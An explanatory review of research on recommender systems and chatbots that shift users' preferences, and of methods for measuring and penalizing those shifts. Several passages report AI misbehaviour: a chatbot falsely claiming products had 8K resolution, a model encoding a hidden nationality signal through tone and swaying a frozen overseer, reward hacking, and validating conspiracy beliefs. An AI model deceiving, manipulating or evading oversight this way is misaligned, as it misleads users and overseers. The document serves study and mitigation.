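The method starts from each user's past menus and choices. The menu at step $t$ is $s_t$, and the item the user picked from it is $x_t$. The choices depend on an internal state that nobody observes, which includes the user's preferences, $u_t$, and anything else that affects their later behavior, such as what they expect the feed to offer next. Items and preferences are lists of numbers, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model, and the value of an item to the user is the inner product $x \cdot u$.

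To get from choices to preferences, the method needs a choice model, an assumed rule linking what a person prefers to what they pick from the options shown. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model, which economists also use to study demand:

$$P(x \mid s, u) = \frac{e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}}{\sum_{x' \in s} e^{\beta\, x' \cdot u}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how consistently people pick what they value most. Suppose a viewer's menu contains only a documentary, which she values at 0.8, and a comedy, which she values at 0.6. She picks at random if $\beta$ is 0, and picks the documentary 55 percent of the time if $\beta$ is 1, 69 percent if it is 4, and 88 percent if it is 10.

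Training then works as follows.

1. The network reads a user's menus and choices up to some step and outputs a belief about their preferences at the next step, which is a probability for each taste they might have.
2. The choice model combines this belief with the next menu to give a probability for each item on it.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the items people really picked get higher probabilities.

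In symbols, the second step is

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, s_{t+1}) = \sum_u P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid \text{history}).$$

The network has data only on menus and choices, not on preferences. Because it takes the menu into account, it should distinguish a change in what the feed shows from a change in taste. This would help in a case like the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, where viewing probably changed for weeks because the feeds had changed.

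Once the network is trained, the company can use it to simulate a policy that has never run. The network reads a real user's history and estimates their preferences. The new policy picks a menu, and the program draws the user's choice at random according to the predicted probabilities. It adds the menu and the choice to the history and repeats this for as many steps as the company wants to look ahead. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's tastes under the new policy.

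A forecast that starts from users' preferences today includes any changes the old recommender has already caused. If the old recommender has pushed someone to an extreme, the forecast for a similar new one may show almost no further change. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimate a user's original preferences from their later behavior and simulate the new recommender from the user's first day on the platform.

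Both versions depend on the training data. A new policy may produce histories unlike any in the company's records, and the network's predictions could then be badly wrong. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms will have records from many different policies, which would make such errors less likely.

### A test with simulated users

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because with real users they couldn't have checked whether the predicted preferences were right. In the simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, so it is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if in opposite directions. Users start with tastes near 130 degrees.

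Users with some tastes choose more consistently than others. This consistency, measured by $\beta$, peaks at 1 for a taste of 80 degrees and at 4 for a taste of 270 degrees. If a menu covers the whole circle evenly, the logit rule implies that each choice gives a user at 80 degrees an average value of about 0.45 and a user at 270 degrees about 0.86. A recommender can therefore almost double a user's engagement by moving them from the first taste to the second, without improving its menus.

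The simulated users also adopt a new taste at each step. They give most of the weight to their current taste, but favor tastes that would be easy to satisfy with the menus they expect. They expect future menus to contain items like the most common ones on the current menu. Under these rules, tastes tend to move toward 80 or 270 degrees. With random menus, most users drifted toward 80 degrees. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them toward 270 degrees, and a myopic one did the same less strongly.

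The researchers trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each and kept another 2,500 for checking. They compared the network with an oracle, a calculation that uses the true rules of taste change to make the best possible estimate from the same menus and choices. On the 2,500 histories kept for checking, the network predicted users' next preferences about as well as the oracle did.

The researchers then gave the method a wrong choice model, with incorrect values of $\beta$ around the circle. Its estimates stayed close to the oracle's when the error was small but got worse as the error grew. The wrong model also predicted users' choices less accurately. Since a company can observe those choices, it could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts best. But the test was fairly gentle, since the wrong model still had the logit form. Real people's choices may not fit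 that form, for example if they pick whatever is at the top of the list.

The researchers then had the network predict how tastes would develop if every menu were random, something no policy in the training data had done. The forecast closely resembled what happened to 1,000 simulated users. However, this situation was not very different from the training data, because half of the histories came from a policy that offered the full range of content at least four times out of five. The second version of the method, which reconstructs a user's original tastes, did somewhat worse.

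Predictions about a recommender that pursues engagement are more important, and their errors could be large. One way to measure a shift is to score the items users chose against their tastes at the time, score the same items against their original tastes, and take the difference. For a recommender trained on the simulated users, the true difference was 7.57 points and the network's estimate was 4.30, which was 43% too low. For a recommender trained inside the network's own simulation, the estimate was 7.29 and the true difference was 7.64. A company using these estimates would have learned that both recommenders change people a lot, but it would have badly underestimated the first one's effect.

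### One run of clicks, several explanations

A model can predict choices perfectly and still be wrong about preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different estimates of someone's preferences may imply exactly the same choices, and then more data of the same kind won't show which estimate is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem. It caused little trouble in the simulation, where the researchers restricted the network's estimates to a form that suited the simulated users.

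Suppose that $\beta$ is 4 for the viewer who values documentaries at 0.8 and comedies at 0.6. Every evening her menu offers one of each. She picks the comedy 31 percent of the time at first and 69 percent of the time a month later. The table gives three explanations that fit her clicks equally well.

| What happened | Value of the comedy | Value of the documentary | Chance that she picks the comedy |
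|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.6 | 0.8 | 31% |
| Her taste changed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 69% |
| She now believes that comedies will be gone tomorrow, so she hurries to watch them | 0.6 + 0.4 | 0.8 | 69% |
| She is bored with documentaries for the moment | 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.4 | 69% |

The explanations lead to different forecasts for a new feed. A changed taste might last for years. The effect of the belief would disappear once she learned that the comedies were staying, and the boredom would probably wear off.

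A user's evaluations may also shift because she has learned more about a taste that never changed. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) shows that a consumer with fixed preferences can give shifting and inconsistent evaluations if she is still learning what she likes from a skewed selection. For example, if every comedy on her feed has the same lead actor, she can't tell whether she likes comedies or the actor.

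Under the logit rule, her choices also don't show how much she enjoys her evenings overall. If both values fall by 0.5, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the two. A feed that reduced her enjoyment of everything equally would therefore not change her choices if she always had to pick something, as Carroll and colleagues' simulated users do. The researchers suggest adding an option to pick nothing. That would help, but someone who watches out of craving might not take it even when she no longer enjoys the videos.

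To tell these explanations apart, the company needs to change something besides the feed's usual menus. It could test for boredom by leaving documentaries out of the feed for two weeks. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models boredom as a drop in enjoyment that wears off with time away, so if she returns to documentaries after the break, she was probably just tired of them. The company could test the belief by telling her that everything on the menu will be available all month. To test for learning, it could show her comedies with different actors. If she still prefers comedies after these tests, a change in taste becomes the most plausible explanation.

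Economists have a similar problem in explaining why shoppers keep buying the same brand. Shoppers may have grown loyal to it, they may be avoiding the effort of looking for alternatives, or they may still be learning about other brands. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) found that loyalty fitted their data but search and learning did not. Records of choices can therefore sometimes rule out rival explanations.

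Asking people what they expect can also help. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment with more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films. For each user, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated most suitable into three groups. The site recommended films from the first group, and the researchers also surveyed users about them. For the second group, they only asked users how good they expected the films to be. They left the third group alone as a comparison.

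Users watched about 1.2 percent of the films in the comparison group, 1.4 percent of those that appeared only in surveys, and 3.0 percent of those the site recommended. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations closer to the site's predicted rating. Recommendations therefore changed what people watched partly by changing what they believed about the films. A method that used only their choices could have recorded this change in beliefs as a change in taste.

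### Measuring the change directly

A company can try the new system on a small share of its users and measure what happens to them, instead of inferring preferences from old records.

The simplest way to estimate a shift is to keep a long-term holdout group on an old or unpersonalized system while other users get the new one. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which 5 percent of customers saw popular products while the other 95 percent got the company's usual recommendations. If customers are assigned to the groups at random, aging and changes in fashion will affect both groups about equally. But to find out what a recommender does to people in a year, the company has to run it for a year, and by then it will have changed the people who used it.

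A holdout experiment should also end by having both groups choose from the same menu. Suppose each person makes one choice, and about half of the holdout group picks a comedy. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, the company needs about 1,600 people in each group. For a difference of 1 point, it needs about 39,000, which is easy for a large platform but not for most university researchers. Boredom could still hide a shift if people who have had a year of comedies pick documentaries for a change.

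Random exposure makes what people see less dependent on what the system already knows about them. Netflix's recommender shows some titles partly at random to learn about viewers. To check their model, Zielnicki and colleagues used an experiment that added more variation for five weeks, across eight groups of about a million users each. Data like these show how people respond to menus they wouldn't normally get, which is what Carroll and colleagues' network needs to learn. But as Dean and Morgenstern point out, a system can observe someone's response to an item only by recommending it, and the recommendation may change the preference being measured.

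Repeated surveys can reveal things that behavior doesn't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from MovieLens, which had asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. These forecasts correlated at 0.69 with the ratings the members later gave. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. However, the trained recommenders ranked each member's films about as accurately as the member did.

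People may be worse at predicting how they will change. Chen and colleagues cite Kahneman and Snell, who found that people mispredict how repeated exposure will affect their liking for something. A viewer may predict better than the feed whether she will enjoy a film on Friday, but have little idea what she will enjoy after a year of comedies. A company would therefore have to survey her again after the year rather than rely on her forecast.

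Surveys also miss most people. MovieLens members ignored 98.8 percent of the 3 million prompts, and only 551 of the 26,020 forecasts they made could be matched with a suitable later rating. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) warn in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* that the people who answer and the films they answer about aren't a random selection.

### How much preferences move anyway

To recognize a shift caused by a system, a company has to know how much people's answers vary without it. The findings of two recent studies seem to conflict on this.

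In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had written a few sentences in 2023 about how they wanted AI models to behave. About 22 months later, the researchers showed them what they had written, and 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used AI language models every day had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 percent. Almost half of the participants edited their statements, but most edits were small. Only one theme, wanting personalized guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2 to 49.8 percent of participants.

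In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found more instability within two weeks. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session included 60 pairs of patients, six of which came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, responses to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. People were least consistent when the choice involved many trade-offs.

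The studies asked for different things. A general statement, such as a wish for honest and concise answers, can stay true for years even if the person who wrote it wavers over close decisions. People who see their own words again may also feel some pressure to stand by them, whereas the kidney study made it hard for participants to remember their earlier answers. The PRISM-X participants were also inconsistent when they made specific comparisons. They rated and ranked the same four chatbots after talking to them, and the highest-rated chatbot came first in the ranking only 68.8 percent of the time.

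People can give inconsistent answers without any change in their preferences. Under the logit rule, someone with fixed preferences may have a 90 percent chance of choosing patient A each time she sees a certain pair. She will then choose the other patient about 10 percent of the time, which is within the range that Keswani and colleagues found.

The kidney study found some signs of real change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and these models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Some people also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from people's choices alone and also need their reasons.

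A company that compared its users' choices before and after a launch would find many changes even if the new system had no effect. With a large enough comparison group, random changes roughly cancel out.

The 92 percent figure is also weak evidence that chatbots don't change people's preferences. The study had no comparison group that didn't use AI, and only about a third of the original 1,500 participants took part in the follow-up. Someone whose standards had changed gradually might interpret her old statement differently and sincerely agree with it.

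### Real platforms and artificial users

No published study seems to have applied the full method of Carroll and colleagues to a real platform since 2022. The closest is the Netflix model built by Zielnicki and colleagues. It includes a network that takes a viewer's watch history and outputs a list of numbers representing their current preferences. A logit rule then gives the probability that the viewer chooses each title or watches nothing, with a bonus for titles that Netflix is recommending. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025.

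Their results show that the main components work with millions of real people. But their experiment checked only the model's predictions about viewing, not the preferences it inferred. They also didn't report how those preferences would change over months with a different recommender, which a company would need to know to predict the shift that recommender would cause.

Other studies have tracked changes in real data without establishing what caused them. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) follows readers' changing interests in book data, including one reader whose interest in children's books fell sharply. A recommender might cause such a change, but so might a child growing up. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) uses Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to study how hard it was for users to change their preferences. Rystrøm warns that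 the sample may be biased and that the measure may not capture what it should.

Some researchers use language models to simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films, and they began to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. Repeated exposure has a similar effect on people, but this result is weak evidence about real viewers because the language model may be reproducing a pattern described in its training data. *SimUSER* calls for further validation.

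PRISM-X compared artificial users with the people they were imitating. GPT-4o played each participant, using the participant's background and self-described values and preferences. On average, the artificial users ranked the four chatbots almost exactly as people did. But when GPT-4o read a participant's conversations and had to pick that person's favorite chatbot, it was right only 40.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When it held the conversations itself, it was right 32.3 percent of the time. Artificial users may therefore help a company predict which system people will like better on average, but they predict individual preferences poorly. This comparison also didn't test whether artificial users change as people do.

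Companies could get better evidence from experiments they have already run. A company could train Carroll and colleagues' network only on data from before an old A/B test, then compare its predictions of what each group would choose with what they chose. If the company then gave both groups the same menu, it could also check the predicted difference in their tastes. It is too late to add a shared menu to most old tests, because the company has since moved everyone to the same system, but it could plan one for its next test.

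## Penalizing induced shifts and removing the reward for them

Once a company can predict, even roughly, how a new recommender would change its users' tastes, it can use that prediction in training. It can penalize the recommender when tastes change too much, or calculate the score so that changing them earns no reward. Researchers have proposed both, along with caps on total influence and ratings that people give only after seeing the consequences. Most of the evidence comes from simulations.

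### A penalty for leaving a trusted course

Carroll and colleagues proposed a penalty in the same 2022 paper as their prediction method. They specified a few trusted ways for tastes to change, called safe shifts, and penalized a recommender for departing from them. They did this without trying to define a bad change in taste. The penalty is deliberately cautious, so even a change that benefits the user can lower the recommender's score.

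As before, $x_t$ is the item a user picks at step $t$ and $u_t$ is their taste at that step. Write $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ for the taste they would have had on the trusted course. The distance between the two courses is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

The formula scores each chosen item twice, once by the user's actual taste and once by the taste the user would have had on the trusted course, and adds up the differences. If a viewer values comedies at 0.9 but would have valued them at 0.6 on the trusted course, each comedy she picks adds 0.3.

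The formula can miss a change in taste. Suppose that, on the circle of tastes in the researchers' simulation, a user's taste moves from 130 to 190 degrees while she picks items at 160 degrees. Each item is 30 degrees from both tastes and scores 0.87 under both, so the formula gives a distance of zero even though her taste has moved 60 degrees.

Carroll and colleagues used two safe shifts. In one, users keep their initial preferences forever, which they call a very crude standard. The other is meant to capture how tastes would develop naturally, ideally in someone who could see and take in all the available content instead of a small part selected by a feed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the researchers used a recommender that picks its menus at random as a substitute.

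The training objective gives equal weight to three scores for the same choices:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\right)\right]$$

Here $u_0$ is the user's initial taste, and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ is the taste they would have had with random menus. Maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing engagement minus a third of each distance.

The researchers first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users, with exact knowledge of how their tastes changed.

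| Taste used to score the chosen items | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalized | Long horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Taste under random menus | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training produced the most engagement, but what users picked had no value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty reduced engagement by 30 percent and greatly raised the other two scores.

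With the penalty, the chosen items suited users' initial tastes better (6.21) than their current ones (5.28). The distance from the initial course is therefore 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, although a true distance cannot be negative. The objective rewards a recommender for serving people's old tastes, even if those tastes have changed for reasons of their own.

The sum is a weak measure of success because the penalized recommenders were trained to raise it, so a high sum shows that training worked but not that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users' tastes. The penalty would prevent less on a platform where changing tastes brings the recommender little reward.

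A real company wouldn't know the true rules of taste change, so the researchers repeated the training inside the simulation that their network had learned from past choices. They then tested both recommenders on the original simulated users. The penalized one scored 5.48 on engagement, compared with 6.40 for the unpenalized one. It scored 5.61 by initial taste, compared with −1.24, and 4.43 by the random baseline, compared with −1.83. The penalty worked almost as well as it had when training used the true rules, and it reduced engagement by only 14 percent.

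The network's estimates again made the unpenalized recommender look safer than it was. They put its score by the random baseline at 1.48, when the actual score was −1.83, but they still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

### Scoring actions as if people stayed on course

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, also start from the difficulty of writing down which preferences people should have. They call something a delicate state if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their method ignores whatever an action achieves by changing the delicate state. If $a$ is the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action and $Z$ the delicate state, the score is

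$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\right],$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate state would have taken after the default action. The rest of the world responds to $a$ as usual. They call this a path-specific objective because it counts only the effects that reach the reward by permitted paths.

They illustrate it with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river.

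| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point | 1 point |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points |
| Barge into the person | The person falls in, 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10 points. A designer could prevent that here by subtracting 11 points for pushing, but the method is for cases where nobody can write such a rule. The method treats the person's position as delicate and scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person and taking the short way now earns 0 points, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

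If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short way. That sounds callous, but people would often want a system to adapt to changes in their tastes that it didn't cause. A viewer who discovers jazz through a friend presumably wants her feed to include more of it.

The same calculation would protect Bob. A feed with a long horizon scored highest by converting him to conspiracy theories. If his original view is held fixed, showing him conspiracy content loses 100 points every time and doing nothing earns 10, so the feed does nothing at any horizon. But if a friend converted him, a feed that held his current view fixed would start showing him conspiracy content.

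Marking the wrong state as delicate can also do harm. In the earlier clickbait example, looking further ahead discouraged clickbait because clickbait destroyed trust. If a designer treats trust as delicate, its later loss no longer counts against clickbait, and the feed goes back to showing clickbait to anyone who trusts it.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt avoided this in their own test, which used the toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty, since earning loyalty through good service is legitimate. They tried three ways of setting the natural course of interests: simulating random recommendations, assuming that each user's interest in their favorite topic grows slightly at each step, and keeping interests fixed at their starting point. All three slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy.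 Simulating random recommendations, which the researchers consider the most principled choice, did marginally better than the other two.

### Not seeking a change and not causing one

Users' interests still drifted in that test because the path-specific objective removed only the reward for changing them. Any recommender changes users in this simulation, and an accurate one changes them faster than a random one because it keeps showing them the same topics.

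The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are exposed to influences that pull in many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason for doubt, because the algorithmic feed could have shifted people's opinions without being rewarded for it.

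A penalty based on initial preferences gives the recommender an incentive to keep people's preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues argue that it is often better for a system to have no incentive to change people than to have an incentive to keep them the same, because people should remain free to change their minds after hearing good arguments or evidence.

Path-specific scores are also hard to calculate. They combine what happens when the system acts with how the person would have developed if it hadn't, and no experiment can put the same person in both situations. A company therefore needs a simulator or extra assumptions about how people change, except for effects that last a single step.

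Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues propose, does not require a model of the person. Suppose a company trains 20 recommenders on 20 separate groups of users and moves every recommender to the next group at each step. If the first recommender makes its group easier to predict, the recommender that moves there next gets the benefit. Changing its users therefore gives the first recommender no advantage when the company copies the best performers and discards the worst.

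This is why swapping prevented most failures in the unit tests. The exception was a small population with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping also requires groups that don't influence one another, which is hard to arrange among people who share videos with their friends.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt looked further into why swapping failed in the news recommender. At first it slowed learning, so the recommendations were worse and users' interests drifted less. Later, the variety of users made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted more than they did without swapping. They also point out that recommenders eventually return to groups they have already changed, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

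### Changing tastes on purpose

A company may care more about where tastes are heading than about how far they move. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, studied a platform that never recommends harmful content but whose users can find it elsewhere. If $p$ is the chance that a user picks something the platform recommends, and $h$ is the harmful share of what they pick on their own, then

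$$\text{chance of harm} = (1-p)\,h.$$

If tastes are fixed, so is $h$. With $h$ at 10 percent, raising $p$ from 70 to 80 percent lowers the chance of harm from 3 to 2 percent. The recommendations that get the most clicks are then also the least harmful, so adding a penalty for harm, however large, changes nothing.

The penalty starts to matter if recommendations can change $h$. Suppose one feed gets 80 percent of users' choices but gives them a taste for violence that raises $h$ to 30 percent, so the chance of harm is 6 percent. A tamer feed that gets 75 percent of choices and leaves $h$ at 10 percent has a 2.5 percent chance of harm. A company that assumed fixed tastes would choose the first feed, believing it was safer.

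Chee and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, tested a recommender that accounts for changes in users' tastes. They used real film ratings to create 100 simulated users in each of five genres, whose tastes moved toward what they watched. Films counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated them "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. For action films, users chose the recommended film 81.0 percent of the time and a harmful one 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 and 7.1 percent with a recommender that assumed fixed tastes. The new recommender did better on both measures in every genre.

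It got more clicks partly because users came to like what it offered. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would discourage some of these changes in what users like, whereas this method encourages them if they lead away from the listed harms. Someone has to write that list, and a feed that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist would be allowed unless the list included conspiracy content.

### A budget for influence

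Kanwal and Tran propose allowing a limited amount of influence of any kind. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at step $t$ between a person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline, the course used for comparison. A system is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step.}$$

$B$ is a total budget, and the second limit is meant to stop preferences from changing too fast. They present this as a sketch, with no experiments, and don't specify how to measure the distance or how large the limits should be.

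As written, the second limit caps how far a person can ever be from the baseline, because $\Delta_t$ is the whole gap from the baseline at step $t$. It still lets the system open the entire allowed gap in one step. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

The total budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If a system moves someone by 0.1 at the start and the change lasts for 100 steps, it uses 10 units of the budget, as much as a change of 1 that lasts for 10 steps. This makes sense for a harmful habit, but it means that a permanent benefit, such as a love of reading, uses more of the budget than almost anything else a system can give someone.

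Because the formula compares expected preferences, opposite changes can cancel out. A feed that was equally likely to push someone to either political extreme could leave the average unchanged and use none of its budget. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would detect these changes.

### Asking after the consequences

A chatbot can win approval by changing what people expect to happen. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that reward by collecting ratings after people had learned how their decisions turned out. In their main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three products, but the shopper can't.

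One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated the purchase and revealed something about how it turned out. A language model also played the shoppers and gave the ratings. The simulated outcomes don't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation isn't perfectly accurate. In one example, the version trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, and the other version told the truth.

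Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no difference between a misleading chatbot and an honest one.

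The experiment gave each shopper a fixed requirement, so it tested false beliefs, not changes in what people want. If a chatbot persuaded a buyer that 8K resolution doesn't matter, they could be just as happy with the television a month later. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot that couldn't book trips learned to talk people out of traveling, and those people might well have given it a good rating later.

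Real conversations with Claude suggest that people recognize some harmful influences in hindsight but not others. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. They often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, people had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated, including conspiracy theories, and most still held those beliefs. Delayed ratings would probably have penalized Claude in the first group and rewarded it in the second. The researchers could see only regret expressed in the same conversation, so more people may have felt regret later.

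*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues against using outcomes at all. Its method trains a system to maximize only the immediate reward for each action. To make the system useful over longer tasks, an overseer scores each action by how much good it seems likely to do later. A feed trained this way would not be rewarded for the converted Bob's approval. It would show him the first conspiracy video only if the overseer thought that was a good idea beforehand.

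They tested the method on language models in two-step tasks. In one, a model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to approve or reject it. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favorably than those of an English applicant with identical figures. The model trained with the new method didn't do this.

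The hidden signal came back when the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and based approval of the rewriting on that outcome. The model learned to write summaries that swayed the copy. Hindsight ratings from real people might have a similar weakness, because the system has had time to influence the people who give them. But an overseer who never looks at outcomes has to predict them, and a chatbot can mislead an overseer just as it can mislead a shopper.

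MONA's developers acknowledge that it doesn't prevent flattery within a single reply. They also expect it to reduce performance somewhat, because it can't teach a system good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and none of their tests included a person whose preferences could change.

A more recent method penalizes behavior that people can see in the text. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model regularly check a chatbot's training conversations for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and write new penalties for them. In counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually made the chatbot worse on outside tests. With the penalties, training could continue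 longer and produced better results. The method could catch a counselor that agrees with everything, but it would be less likely to catch one whose replies all look reasonable while slowly making a client dependent, because it examines the conversation and not the client.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the company has to know | What it discourages | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
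| Safe-shift penalty | How tastes would develop with the new system and on the trusted course | Choices that wouldn't suit the trusted tastes | Changes between tastes that suit the same items |
| Path-specific objective | Which state is delicate, and its natural course | Changing people to earn more later | Side effects of good service |
| Context swapping | Which groups of users are separate | Investing in users who will be easier to serve later | Changes caused by accurate recommendations |
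| Harm-aware recommendation | Which items are harmful, and how tastes respond to what people watch | Drift toward the listed harms | Any other change |
| Influence budget | Preferences with the system and under the baseline, and an acceptable limit | Large average departures | Small changes, and opposite ones that cancel out |
| Hindsight ratings | How people's decisions are likely to turn out | Misleading people about the outcome | Changes that people are happy with afterward |
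| One-step training with an overseer | Which actions will do good later | Strategies that take several steps | Flattery in a single reply |

Some of the methods could work together. Hindsight ratings could discourage false promises while a safe-shift penalty discouraged the chatbot from talking people out of what they want. But any combination would still require deciding which changes are acceptable.

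### Baselines and welcome change

Several of these methods compare people with how they would otherwise have developed, and the choice of that baseline can determine whether a system may teach anyone anything. Suppose a student has learned to enjoy algebra and now values a lesson at 0.8. The lesson is worth only 0.2 by her initial taste, and also by the taste she would have had with random menus. A game clip is worth 0.5 by all three tastes. A feed trained on engagement alone shows her the lesson. Under Carroll and colleagues' objective, the lesson scores 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2 and the clip scores 1.5, so the feed shows her the clip.

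They recognize the problem and say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static. They hedge by combining several imperfect standards, but that doesn't help in this example because neither baseline includes a good teacher.

Kanwal and Tran would let the baseline depend on the setting. For an educational system, they suggest comparing the student with someone who has a human tutor. This comparison would allow the interest in algebra while still flagging a chatbot that made students far more dependent on praise than a tutor would. It requires data on how tutors change students' preferences, and agreement about which tutors to use as the baseline.

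A random recommender is easier to simulate but isn't neutral either. It draws from the platform's catalog, which earlier rankings have shaped. If angry clips fill half the catalog because an old algorithm favored them, about half of the random recommendations will be angry clips too.

Kanwal and Tran note that comparing people with how they would have developed without the system is a poor standard if that development involves addiction, discrimination or violence. For example, a budget for influence measured from a gambling addict's likely future would count recovery as influence and might forbid it.

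The company also has to decide how often to update the baseline. If it measures each yearly release against users' current tastes and allows each release to move them by 0.1, ten releases can move them by 1.0 without breaking the rule. If it never updates the baseline, it will eventually hold adults to the tastes they had as teenagers.

### The cost to the company

A 30 percent loss of engagement would be very large, nearly twice what Zielnicki and colleagues predicted Netflix would lose by showing random titles. However, their figure refers to real viewing, while the 30 percent refers to points in a simulation.

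How much engagement a company loses by adding the penalty depends on which recommender it would otherwise have used. The penalized long-horizon recommender earned about 8 percent less than the unpenalized myopic one, which scored 5.71. The penalized myopic recommender earned more than the unpenalized myopic one, though Carroll and colleagues describe its behavior as somewhat arbitrary. Most of the engagement that the long-horizon recommender lost under the penalty was engagement it had gained by changing its users.

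Equal weights are also a choice. Suppose a company gave engagement a weight of 1 and each of the two safe-shift scores a weight of $w$. Using the figures for exact knowledge, the penalized long-horizon recommender comes out ahead of the unpenalized one if

$$5.28 + 10.78\,w > 7.49 - 1.17\,w,$$

which holds when $w$ is above about 0.18. The company would therefore prefer the penalized recommender even if it cared about each safe-shift score only a fifth as much as about engagement. In a setting where changing tastes was less damaging, the required weight could be much higher.

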